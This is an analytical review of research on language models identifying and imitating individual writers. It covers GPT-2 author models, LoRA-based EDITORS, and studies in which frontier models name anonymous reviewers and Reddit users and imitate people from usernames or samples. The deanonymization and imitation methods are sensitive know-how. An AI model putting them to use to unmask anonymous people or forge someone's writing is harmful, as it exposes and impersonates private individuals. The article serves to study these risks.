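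Stropkay and colleagues conclude that grammatical structure alone is more similar across authors, which may be too strong. Part-of-speech labelling doesn't distinguish "on" from "upon", since both are prepositions, so it removes the best clue to Hamilton. The grammar models of Nini and colleagues, which keep function words, identify writers well. The stopping rule may also have been too lenient for the part-of-speech version. A loss equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens is hard to reach with a full vocabulary but easy with only a few dozen labels, so a model could reach it without learning much about anyone's grammar.

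Huang, Murakami and Grieve (2025), in *Attributing authorship via the perplexity of authorial language models*, found further evidence that content words help identify authors. They fine-tuned a copy of the original GPT-2 on each candidate's writing and chose the candidate whose copy gave the disputed text the lowest perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. On four collections of blogs, news articles and film reviews, with 13 to 62 candidates each, the method averaged 88.1% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the best older method, which used n-grams. When they used the probabilities of only one type of word or only punctuation, nouns worked better than any class of function word, but punctuation worked best.

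Huang and colleagues can also trace an attribution to single words. In a blog post about a new fast-food restaurant, the strongest evidence for the correct author was the word "towns". They suggest that the clue was the blogger's use of it to compare local people with those elsewhere for comic effect. A model that predicts each word from its context might detect this use, which a count of "towns" would miss. The argument is plausible, but common word classes have an advantage in this test because an average over many words is less noisy, and the correlation between a class's frequency and its accuracy was above 0.95. A model fine-tuned on someone's blog also learns what that person writes about.

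### Baum, Thompson and the fifteenth Oz book

Cross-entropy can also measure how similar two authors are. Stropkay and colleagues take the Baum model's loss on Thompson's writing and subtract its loss on Baum's. They do the same with the Thompson model, subtracting its loss on Thompson's writing from its loss on Baum's, and average the two differences. If the Baum model's loss were 0.2 higher on Thompson, and the Thompson model's loss were 0.3 higher on Baum, the distance would be 0.25. Baum and Thompson were close by this measure, while Austen and Thompson were far apart. Shared characters and settings probably explain part of the closeness between Baum and Thompson, and Thompson's efforts to continue Baum's series may also contribute.

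The fifteenth book in that series, *The Royal Book of Oz*, provides a test because its authorship was disputed. It appeared in 1921, two years after Baum's death. The publisher credited it to Baum and said it was based on his notes, but Thompson later said the publisher had invented the notes. Scholars now credit the book to Thompson, and the Thompson model predicted it better than the Baum model did. To check that the models had learned more than the Oz material, Stropkay and colleagues tested them on one non-Oz book by each author. Each model did better on its own author's book. This is encouraging, but two books are too few to show that the method works across subjects.

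### Thirty authors in one adapter

Training a new network for every author is expensive, and a small network writes poorly. Fine-tuning a large model avoids the second problem but can mean adjusting billions of parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it called an adapter. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of numbers, W. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

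W′ = W + B × A

A 4,096-by-4,096 W contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. *LoRA* reports that adapters matched or exceeded the quality of full fine-tuning in tests on four language models.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, used adapters to learn style while reducing the influence of subject matter. Their method, EDITORS, has four steps:

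1. A chat model rewrites each training passage as a list of plain factual statements, which keep the content and lose most of the style.
2. Wang and colleagues train an adapter on these statements, so that it learns mainly content.
3. They find the directions in the model's internal activity to which this content adapter responds most, and then discard the adapter.
4. They train a new adapter on the original passages while removing those directions from the activity that reaches it.

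Removing a direction means setting the activity's component along it to zero. If the model's activity at some point were (3, 4) and content lay along the first axis, the new adapter would receive (0, 4). Real activity has thousands of dimensions, and EDITORS removes only a few of them.

One EDITORS adapter serves all the authors in a collection, unlike the eight GPT-2 models, which were each trained on one author. One version of the adapter learns to name the author of a passage, and a separately trained version learns to write a passage imitating an author named in the prompt. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta.

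The literary collection has 30 authors, including Jack London and Oscar Wilde. Wang and colleagues chose them because an earlier Llama model recognized them poorly. EDITORS identified the author of 82% of passages from unseen books, compared with 76% for an ordinary adapter and 3% for guessing. It did not remove all the content, since its classifier still identified the right author 27% of the time when given only the plain factual statements.

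### Testing the imitations

To test imitation, Wang and colleagues took a five-word opening from each of 30 authors and had the model continue every opening in each author's style, producing 900 passages. On average, six classifiers attributed 56.5% of the EDITORS passages to the intended author, compared with 53.4% of those from ordinary fine-tuning and 23.9% of those GPT-4 wrote from a prompt alone.

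Four of the six classifiers are EDITORS models, which could favor the method. But the other two, STAR and BertAA, are older systems by other researchers, and they also ranked EDITORS first. The six classifiers average about 62% accuracy on real passages from unseen books, and the imitations score close to that. A more serious problem is that BertAA recognized 67% of the imitations but only 43% of the real passages. An averaged voice would make imitations harder to recognize than real passages. Imitations that are easier to recognize may instead exaggerate the author's habits or repeat material from the training books, which the classifiers also learned from.

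Wang and colleagues checked for copying with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many of a passage's short word sequences also occur in the target author's training books. EDITORS scored 27, which they class as moderate overlap, compared with 40 for ordinary fine-tuning and 4 for GPT-4. A variant of EDITORS that first trained an adapter on the unaltered passages was recognized more often, at 59.8%, but its BLEU score was also higher, at 47. Phrases from the training books therefore probably account for some of the recognition.

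A second test assigned the same seven plots for every author, such as a stranded group working together to survive, so that the model could not simply choose an author's usual subject. The classifiers recognized 55% of the EDITORS passages and 11% of GPT-4's, although GPT-4 followed the plots much more closely. Word-for-word matches of at least 25 characters with the target author's books made up only 0.74% of the EDITORS text, and the longest match with any training book was 44 characters, so the model was not copying long passages.

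Bloggers were harder to imitate. When the content was assigned, classifiers choosing among ten bloggers matched 38% of the EDITORS imitations to the blogger being imitated, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The four EDITORS classifiers each recognize more than 90% of these bloggers' real posts. The imitations therefore lacked much of what identifies an ordinary writer, although some of that may have been the bloggers' usual topics.

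### From one author to a general model

The eight GPT-2 models show that next-word prediction can capture enough of a person's writing to distinguish that person from seven others, but not that a general model distinguishes the authors in its training data. In the mixture formula, a model trained only on Baum has to learn P(w | a, c) for one author, whose weight is always 1. A general model has to learn this for millions of authors with shared parameters, and also infer from the context which of them is writing. A network that can learn one author well could still blend authors when it is trained on all of them together.

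EDITORS comes closer to testing whether one model can capture many individual authors, because it trains a single adapter on 30 of them. But it labels every training passage with the author's name and gives the name again in the imitation prompt, so the model never has to infer whose style to continue. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on living novelists, but these 30 authors' books are in the public domain, and Llama's original training probably included many of them. The adapter may have taught Llama the authors' styles, or only made it easier to bring out styles it had already learned.

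Huang and colleagues doubt that a single model can represent many authors. They cite an earlier system that used one shared model with a separate component for each candidate and averaged 72.4% on the same four collections, compared with their own 88.1%. EDITORS weakens that argument. With one adapter for 50 authors, it reached 80% on the news collection and 84% on the blogs, while Huang and colleagues' separate models reached 75% and 84%. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the texts differently, but it suggests that the earlier system scored lower because of its particular design.

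*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It uses the probabilities of a general pretrained model, with no training to identify authors, to measure how well the style of one text transfers to another. With large enough models, this method matched or outperformed embeddings trained specifically for authorship in most settings, and it improved steadily as the models grew. A general model's predictions therefore respond to differences between individual writers.

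## Naming the author of an unsigned text

A general model may predict a text better when the context contains other writing by the same person, but this does not show that the model had learned anything about that person in training. Naming the author is harder without samples for comparison, because the model then has to rely on its training alone.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five chat models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples for comparison. They had to give a name, or a username for Reddit comments, with their evidence and a confidence level. The paper also tests whether models can detect AI-written text and tell which company's model produced it.

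### Texts the models could not have memorized

A model could name the author of a well-known essay because it memorized the essay with its byline. To rule this out, Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts that were private or newly published.

Most of the private texts are 15,136 peer reviews written for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) by 3,342 reviewers, whose names the conference never published. One of the paper's coauthors, who had been a program co-chair, ran this part of the study alone so that nobody else saw the reviews. Another 398 private reviews came from four of the coauthors and two doctoral students.

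The new texts all appeared online after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They are 1,559 signed peer reviews from 47 journals, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words. Desai and colleagues removed bylines, affiliations and other direct clues but left in most citations, including citations of the writer's own work.

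Claude Fable 5.2 has a reported knowledge cutoff of June 2026, but it came out on November 9, after the texts were collected. A reported cutoff generally covers only pretraining, so memorization can be ruled out more firmly for Opus 5.5. The percentages below are the shares of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
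|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| Public reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

For papers, naming any coauthor counts as correct. For the ICML reviews, a name with an abbreviated first name or a missing middle name also counts; Fable 5.2 scores 50.1% when the name must match exactly. AI-written texts lower every model's score on the public reviews. The detector Pangram labels about half of the public reviews AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39.3% of the rest.

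Someone guessing at random from a list of the 3,342 ICML reviewers would be right 0.03% of the time, and the models did not have the list. If all the reviewers are equally likely at the start, a reviewer has even odds of being the author only when the review is about 3,341 times as probable coming from that person as from the average of the others. By comparison, three uses of "upon" in 1,000 words give a likelihood ratio of only about 343 to 1 for Hamilton over Madison.

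Fable 5.2's accuracy on the Reddit comments is 31% when every comment has equal weight, but 24% when every user does, because the most active users are easier to name and also wrote more of the comments. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once.

### Length and confidence

If a model weighs authors as the mixture formula describes, more text should make it easier to settle on one. Fable 5.2's accuracy at naming the author did rise with length, from 13.8% on the 29 stories under 500 words to 43.3% on the 30 stories over 4,000 words. The longer stories may also include more work by established writers, which could explain some of the difference.

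Stated confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones, at least for the stronger models. On the new texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 17%. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right, compared with about 7% of the rest. That quarter contained about four fifths of all its correct answers. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, but its average confidence was 43%.

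Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. Of the 1,240 comments with five valid answers, the model named the right author in all five runs for 25%, in none for 63%, and in some for only 12%. When it was wrong, it usually gave different names on different runs.

These results suggest that the model has learned some people's writing well and others' hardly at all. If it had learned only types of writer, it would have to choose among many similar people for each text. We would then expect it to be right occasionally about many users, rather than every time about a particular group.

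### Subject matter and style

A model can name a text's author without having learned how that person writes. In the mixture formula, P(text | a) covers everything about a text, including its subject, opinions, references and punctuation. A test of whether models capture style has to separate style from the rest.

Citations to one's own work are the most obvious clue, but only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contain them. Fable 5.2 named 80% of those reviewers and 17% of the others. Self-citations help a great deal but are too rare to explain most of the successes.

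Subject matter is more important. Desai and colleagues took 34 papers that Pangram labels human-written and gave Opus 5.5 increasing amounts of each one. They first gave it only five topic keywords and asked it to name a senior and an early-career researcher who work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% when they provided the full text and instead asked who wrote the paper.

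The rise from 53% to 76% amounts to eight papers, and style may not explain all of them, because the full text also shows which datasets the authors used and whose work they cited. The abstract contains some of the authors' prose, so the 53% may reflect style as well as subject matter.

Peer reviews allow a cleaner comparison, because a paper's reviewer did not write its abstract. When Opus 5.5 was given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, it named the reviewer for 2.0% of the 789 public reviews that Pangram does not label AI-written. When given the review itself, it named the reviewer for 28.4%. The first figure is slightly low because the model gave one name per paper and some papers had several reviewers. Even so, the reviews contained information that identified their writers, though it could have been their opinions and expertise as much as their style.

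The models' explanations usually mention both subject matter and style. A reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* wrote "I am primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed long-run changes in income and wellbeing. Fable 5.2 correctly named Caspar Kaiser, explaining that the subject left only a few specialists and that British spelling with slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of those. For a story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited sentences without subjects, sentences that begin with "For", and menacing speech without quotation marks, together with the subject matter. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these cases show which clues were available but not how much each one affected the answer.

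A text's subject matter can help identify its author even without stylistic cues. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked models to pick a paper's authors from five experts in its field, using only the title and abstract. The models did better than human judges, and they could still narrow down the candidates when Gloire and Mitra excluded stylistic and bibliographic cues. Gloire and Mitra attribute this to how researchers choose and frame problems. Choosing among five experts is much easier than naming an author without a list of candidates.

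Facts about a person's life can also identify an author. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a model summarize what users of the technology forum Hacker News had revealed about their background, career and interests. After removing names and other direct identifiers, they gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. The users had all linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The same method identified an estimated 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

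The agent worked from a summary that left out most of the users' wording, and it identified them mainly by finding matching facts on the web. Lermen and colleagues therefore show that anonymous accounts are vulnerable, but their experiment provides little evidence about whether the model itself had learned how any of these people write.

### Rewriting the texts

Rewriting a text in different words is the closest thing to a test of style alone. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make their authors' style less recognizable while keeping the content. It produced two versions of each text. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors, with the following results:

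| Texts | Named from the original (%) | Named from the rewrites (%) | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 38% |
| Public reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 19% |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 10% |

If the rewriting had removed all of the style and none of the content, the last column would give the share of correct answers that depended on style. But it may have kept some of the original sentence structure, which would make style look less important than it is. It may also have dropped revealing details or made the texts look machine-written, either of which would make style look more important than it is. The figure for private reviews comes from only six writers.

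Despite these problems, the results suggest that style mattered for many of the correct answers on private reviews but few of those on papers. A paper's methods and citations remain after rewriting, whereas a short review may contain little besides opinions and style. The small drop for stories is more surprising. Plots, settings and characters may identify a fiction writer more than one would expect, or the rewriting may have preserved more of the narrator's voice than intended.

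A rewrite might hide a writer's identity better if it targeted the clues that give the writer away. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent that combines measured style features with a language model's reasoning to identify who wrote news articles. They then used the agent's reasoning to guide rewrites, which made the writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning. The agent worked best when it had a database to consult, so its accuracy doesn't reflect only what the model learned in training.

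### Which writers the models know

Whether a model can name a text's author depends heavily on how much of that person's writing is online. For each Reddit comment tested, Desai and colleagues counted the user's posts and comments in the same forum over the year to May 2026. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 2% of comments by users with no such activity, 13% by those with 1 to 50 posts and comments, and 69% by those with more than 500. The same was true of fiction, where it named the writer of 4% of stories by authors without a profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and of all 34 stories by authors with at least 10,000 ratings.

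Outsiders cannot inspect these models' training data, so Desai and colleagues asked the models to rate their familiarity with each name or username from 0 to 3, without showing them the text. They asked twice and averaged the answers. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 1.3% to 4.2% of texts by people they rated 0, and of about 58% to 61% of texts by people they rated 3. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's figures were 0% and 76%.

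These ratings predicted success better than public measures of a person's prominence. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings distinguished the accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount a user had posted. For the ICML reviewers, paper and citation counts hardly predicted Fable 5.2's success. The best external measure was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine learning conference in a large public collection of training text, which had a correlation of only 0.31 with success.

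The near-zero results for unfamiliar writers fit the expectation that training does little to teach a model the habits of people whose writing is rare in its data. But a naming test can miss some of what a model has learned. If someone's writing appears in the training data without a name, or under several names, the model could recognize it as one person's work without being able to name the author.

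A wrong answer also does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. Desai and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. On accounts that Fable 5.2 rated slightly familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain. On very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed at about 90% at every setting, and on unfamiliar ones it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%.

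The wording of the question and the software used to ask it can matter even more. Desai and colleagues tested Fable 5.2 in four ways on the same 500 Reddit comments, a sample that overrepresented familiar users. With their usual detailed prompt and direct access to the model, it named 181 users correctly. With a simple request for the username, it named 157. When they sent that simple request through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it named only 22. It refused in most of the other cases, usually because naming the wrong person could do harm. Someone who tried only this last method could have concluded that the model could identify almost none of these writers.

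### Do models name the best-known member of a group?

The journalist Kelsey Piper brought this ability to wider attention in April 2026. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that she gave Claude Opus 4.7 150-word snippets of her unpublished writing, and it named her every time. Semafor's Tom Chivers got a similar result with a passage from his 2019 book. Piper's test is more convincing because the model could not have read her snippets before, whereas it may have read Chivers's book.

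justismills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, offers a less impressive explanation. Piper is one of the best-known writers in a small community whose members write alike. A model might recognize the community's style and then name its most prominent member. It would be right about Piper without having learned anything that distinguishes her from her friends.

Piper's own experiments lend this some support. When she gave Claude a friend's chat messages, it named Piper herself and another member of the friend's circle. It also named people in the same group when given messages from other friends. A model would be expected to do this if it had learned a type of writer but knew only a few writers of that type.

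The explanation works less well for the newer results. Fable 5.2 identified about 225 Reddit users across 32 forums, or roughly seven per forum, so it was not just naming one well-known user in each. At the average of 4.5 reviews per person, its correct answers on the ICML reviews would cover about 1,850 reviewers, many of whom must have had colleagues of similar standing who worked on similar problems. If the model had usually substituted a famous name for an obscure one, it would have given the same wrong name repeatedly, but that happened with at most 94 of the 784 Reddit comments it got wrong in all five runs.

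Both accounts may be right about different people. A model that has read thousands of comments by one user can tell that user from others with the same interests, but it can only place a stranger in a group. Models can identify more people as they improve. Fable 5.2 matched nearly twice as many Reddit comments to their writers as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

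It is unclear how well this knowledge carries over to other subjects, even for people with a lot of published writing. An academic commenting on the essay by justismills reports that Claude 4.7 could not identify them from their travel writing and opinion pieces, although hundreds of pages of their technical writing are online under their real name. Telling the model their field did not help. This is only an anecdote, but the tests by Desai and colleagues don't answer the question either, because their reviewers reviewed papers in their own fields and their Reddit users mostly wrote in forums they visited regularly. A fairer test of style would ask writers whom a model can identify to write about a new subject.

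### Imitating a user from a username

Recognizing a writer and writing like one are different abilities, although both depend on P(text | a) in the mixture formula. Desai and colleagues tested the connection between them on 565 Reddit accounts. For each account, they gave Opus 5.5 the username and the name of a forum and asked for two comments in that user's style. They provided no writing samples, so the model could draw only on what it had learned about the user in training. They then gave Opus 5.5 each comment without the username and asked who had written it. An imitation counted as successful if the model named the intended user.

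Desai and colleagues divided the accounts by whether Opus 5.5 had rated them familiar and whether it had identified them from real comments:

| Opus 5.5 and the account | Accounts | Accounts with at least one successful imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and identified | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Identified but not rated familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

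They conclude that the knowledge a model uses to recognize a writer also lets it write like that writer. The contrast between 45% and 0% seems to support this, but much of it follows from the design, because a judge that does not know an account cannot name it, however good the imitation is. The 149 unknown users would probably have scored zero even if Opus 5.5 had copied their real comments word for word. The same problem affects the 219 familiar accounts that Opus 5.5 had failed to identify from their own writing.

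The 45% is therefore the most informative result, but an account counted as a success if either of its two comments worked. The 74 successful accounts had between 74 and 148 successful comments out of 332, so the success rate for single comments is between 22% and 45%.

Because the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have recognized its own idea of a user instead of the user's actual style. Suppose Opus 5.5 associates an account with complaints about one programming language and frequent semicolons. It could write a comment with both and then name the account on that basis, even if the real person uses semicolons no more than anyone else. Another judge, or an older stylometric method, might not attribute that comment to the account.

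Subject matter could produce the same result without any imitation of style. Nothing in the test prevented Opus 5.5 from writing about a user's favorite topic, job or current project. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by assigning the same plots to every author they imitated. Similarly, Opus 5.5 could imitate several users commenting on one unfamiliar question, so that the judge would have to tell them apart by how they wrote. A better test would also use a different model as the judge and measure how close the imitations are to the user's real comments, compared with comments by other people in the same forum.

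The test is evidence against the strict form of the averaged-voice view. Given only a username, Opus 5.5 wrote text distinctive enough for a judge with no list of candidates to name the right account, which could not happen if the model always wrote in the same way about the same things. But even though Opus 5.5 was itself the judge, it recognized its imitations of fewer than half of the accounts it could identify from real comments. This may be because a single telling detail can be enough to recognize a writer, whereas an imitator has to know which details to include and keep its own habits out of the rest.

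## Imitating ordinary people from a few samples

Opus 5.5 could imitate some Reddit users from their usernames because it had learned about them in training. Most people have published too little for that, so a model has to infer their style from samples in its prompt.

Two studies, from 2025 and 2026, tested this ability on people who are not famous. They used models released in 2024 and 2025, which are far less capable than today's. Their results are therefore mainly a baseline for newer models, such as those Gupta and Ishihara tested on product reviews.

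### Four hundred everyday writers

Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that developed EDITORS, tested how well six chat models could imitate 400 writers in *Catch Me If You Can?* The writers were 50 Reuters journalists, 150 Enron employees, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 summarized about half of each person's texts. For each imitation, a model received one of these summaries, a target length and five of the person's other texts, chosen at random. It then had to write a text that covered the summary in that person's style. The five samples averaged 1,500 to 2,900 words in total, depending on the genre. Each model wrote more than 40,000 imitations.

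Wang and colleagues used four kinds of evaluator. An attribution classifier, trained on the person's other texts, predicts who wrote an imitation, and its prediction counts as correct if the target is among its top five candidates. A verification classifier compares the imitation with the real text behind the summary and predicts whether one person wrote both. A style model describes each author by measurable features of vocabulary and grammar and measures how far the imitation is from that description. The commercial detector GPTZero estimates whether a human wrote the text.

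The table shows how often the attribution classifiers put the right author in their top five, in percent.

| Text | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| No samples (four models) | 84–88 | 27–29 | 19 | 16–20 |
| GPT-4o, five samples | 87 | 60 | 27 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini, five samples | 87 | 56 | 26 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples | 92 | 60 | 36 | 44 |
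| Gemma 3 27B, five samples | 93 | 62 | 31 | 39 |
| The person's real texts | 95 | 80 | 90 | 96 |

The row without samples is the most useful check because the models were given only the summary, with no examples of the person's writing. The classifiers still recognized more than 80% of these models' news articles. Wang and colleagues think this is because each journalist covers distinct topics, so the high scores for news are weak evidence that the models imitated style. Samples roughly doubled the scores for emails and blogs, so the models did pick up something from them. Some of that may have been topic rather than style, because five samples also show what a person usually writes about.

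The verification results were different. The next table shows the percentage of imitations that the verification classifiers attributed to the author of the real text.

| Text | News | Emails | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No samples (four models) | 93–94 | 85–86 | 49–57 | 8–10 |
| GPT-4o, five samples | 95 | 96 | 64 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini, five samples | 95 | 97 | 60 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples | 97 | 96 | 66 | 21 |
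| Gemma 3 27B, five samples | 97 | 96 | 56 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3, five samples | 97 | 96 | 50 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, five samples | 95 | 96 | 65 | 18 |
| Accuracy on pairs of real texts | 89 | 89 | 88 | 91 |

The last row gives the classifiers' accuracy on a mixture of pairs, 40% by the same author and 60% by different authors. The models' higher scores on news and emails don't mean that they beat a human score, because a classifier that always answered "same author" would get 40% on this test and 100% on the imitations.

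The mix of same-author and different-author pairs does allow a rough comparison. On blogs, the classifiers were wrong about 8.6% of all pairs. Assuming the worst case for each type of pair, where it accounts for all the errors, they accepted at least 78% of same-author pairs (1 − 8.6/40) and at most 14% of different-author pairs (8.6/60). They accepted 17% to 21% of the imitations, which is much closer to the rate for different authors than to the rate for the same author.

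The same calculation raises doubts about the email scores. The classifiers accepted at most 19% of real pairs by different Enron employees, but 85% of emails by models that had seen no samples. Most of the difference is probably because an imitation covers the same content as the real email it is compared with. Giving the models samples raised the rate by only about 11 percentage points, to 96%.

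The imitations did better when compared with style models. In a follow-up with three language models and 50 bloggers, 83% of imitations were closer to their target's style model than to other authors', about the same as for real posts in the main test, which had 100 bloggers. But the imitations were further from the target's style model than the person's own texts were, so the language models seem to have moved toward each person's style, but not far enough. The imitations did worse on GPTZero, which classified more than 99% of the real texts as human, but only 54% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's emails and less than 1% of GPT-4o's blog posts.

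### More samples did not help much

If a model weighted possible writers as the mixture formula describes, its imitation of a person should get closer as it is given more of that person's text. Wang and colleagues varied the number of samples from two to ten, and all four measures changed very little. Ten blog posts contain about 3,000 words, three times as many as the passage in which the word "upon" alone was strong evidence for Hamilton, so the samples probably contained plenty of evidence about style that the models did not use.

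Matching the samples to the topic of the new text made the imitation worse. When all five samples were on that topic, the attribution score fell from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one topic show less of the person's stylistic range. When the model was also given the opening of the real text, up to 50 words, GPTZero rated the continuations as more human, but attribution did not consistently improve.

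Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 0 to make their results reproducible, which may have made the imitations worse. That setting can remove a writer's habits from the output even when the model has learned them. It probably doesn't fully explain the failure, since Zeng and Nini left the temperature at its default and their models' imitations also failed.

### Rewriting one text as many people

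Zeng and Nini modeled their experiment on a forensic case in which someone uses a victim's messages to forge a new one, and a linguist has to decide whether the victim wrote it. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages and chats by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people. From each dataset, they picked one text by someone who was not an imitation target and had GPT-4o rewrite it in the style of each target, using that target's messages as examples.

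Every target in a collection got the same source text, so differences between the imitations could not come from their content. However, a rewrite may keep some of the original writer's phrasing or sentence structure, which would make it less like the target. The results for each collection also depend on a single source text.

Zeng and Nini tried four ways of prompting:

- A single instruction asked GPT-4o to rewrite the text as the author of the examples.
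- In self-prompting, GPT-4o first wrote its own detailed instructions for imitating the target and then followed them.
- A role-playing prompt told it that it specialized in mimicry and listed features to watch, such as punctuation, modal verbs, rare words and spelling mistakes.
- In tree-of-thoughts prompting, GPT-4o proposed three plans and voted for the best, then wrote five drafts and voted again.

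Six verification systems evaluated the results. Three of them, LambdaG, the impostors method and n-gram tracing, used text with the content words masked. N-gram tracing looks for character sequences that two texts share. The other three, LUAR, STAR and AdHominem, are neural networks and used the full text.

The systems' raw scores are on different scales, so Zeng and Nini calibrated them. Calibration uses pairs of texts with known authors to convert each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

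LLR = log [P(score | same author) ÷ P(score | different authors)]

A positive LLR favors the target as the author, a negative one favors someone else, and zero favors neither. In base 10, odds of 343 to 1 for the target give an LLR of about 2.5, and the same odds against give about −2.5.

Most of the imitations had negative LLRs in all three collections. STAR gave the strongest rejections, while AdHominem's scores were close to zero and so often inconclusive. Confidence was highest for the tweets and lowest for the emails. No prompting method was consistently best, and the elaborate ones did not reliably outperform the single instruction. A lack of detail in the basic prompt about what to imitate therefore does not fully explain GPT-4o's difficulty.

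These results seem to conflict with the 96% that GPT-4o achieved on emails from the same company in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Zeng and Nini point out that Wang and colleagues trained their own verification classifiers instead of using established forensic systems. Content probably matters too, since Wang and colleagues compared an imitation with a real email on the same subject, whereas Zeng and Nini's source text came from someone other than the target. Zeng and Nini also used emails without signatures and routine greetings, which a model could otherwise copy.

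### Rejected more often than strangers

Zeng and Nini compared how often each system rejected GPT-4o's imitations with how often it rejected real texts by other people. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected the imitations slightly less often, so the imitations occasionally worked. LUAR and STAR rejected the imitations more often in all three collections, although even a failed imitation might be expected to do at least as well as a random stranger's text.

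The largest difference was on the Enron emails, where LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher, in relative terms, for imitations than for real emails by other people. Since a rejection rate cannot exceed 100%, LUAR can have rejected at most 59% of the real emails (1 ÷ 1.69), so it wrongly accepted at least two in five. N-gram tracing's rejection rate was 40% higher for imitations, so it rejected at most 71% of the real emails. Something about the imitations made them easier to reject, but the increases were this large partly because both systems had wrongly accepted many of the real emails.

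### People repeat themselves

Zeng and Nini's explanation is that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does. Nini and colleagues compare a person's grammar to handwriting or gait, a habit that becomes stronger with use. Someone who often begins emails with "just" will probably do so again, and verification systems depend on such repetition. An imitation that uses a favorite phrase once and then varies the wording does not reproduce the habit of repeating it.

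They tested this with three measures of variety, after cutting all the texts to the same length. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its uses across those words. If p(w) is the share of the text that word w makes up, it is:

H = −Σ p(w) × log₂ p(w)

The third measure is the size of the text after compression. A compression program stores repeated sequences only once, so a repetitive text shrinks more.

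In an invented example, a person writes "Just checking in. Just let me know. Just shout if not." An imitation reads "Just checking in. Please let me know. Or shout if not." Both have 11 words. The original uses 9 different words, so its type-token ratio is 0.82 and its entropy is 3.03 bits. The imitation uses 11, so its ratio is 1 and its entropy is 3.46 bits. The imitation may be better written, but it lacks the repeated "just", which was the clearest sign of who wrote the original.

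GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the targets' own writing on all three measures in every collection. This fits with n-gram tracing performing well on the emails, since that method looks for repeated sequences. The explanation is less certain for LUAR and STAR because nobody can see exactly which features they use. Some of the variety may also have come from the source texts, since each collection had only one.

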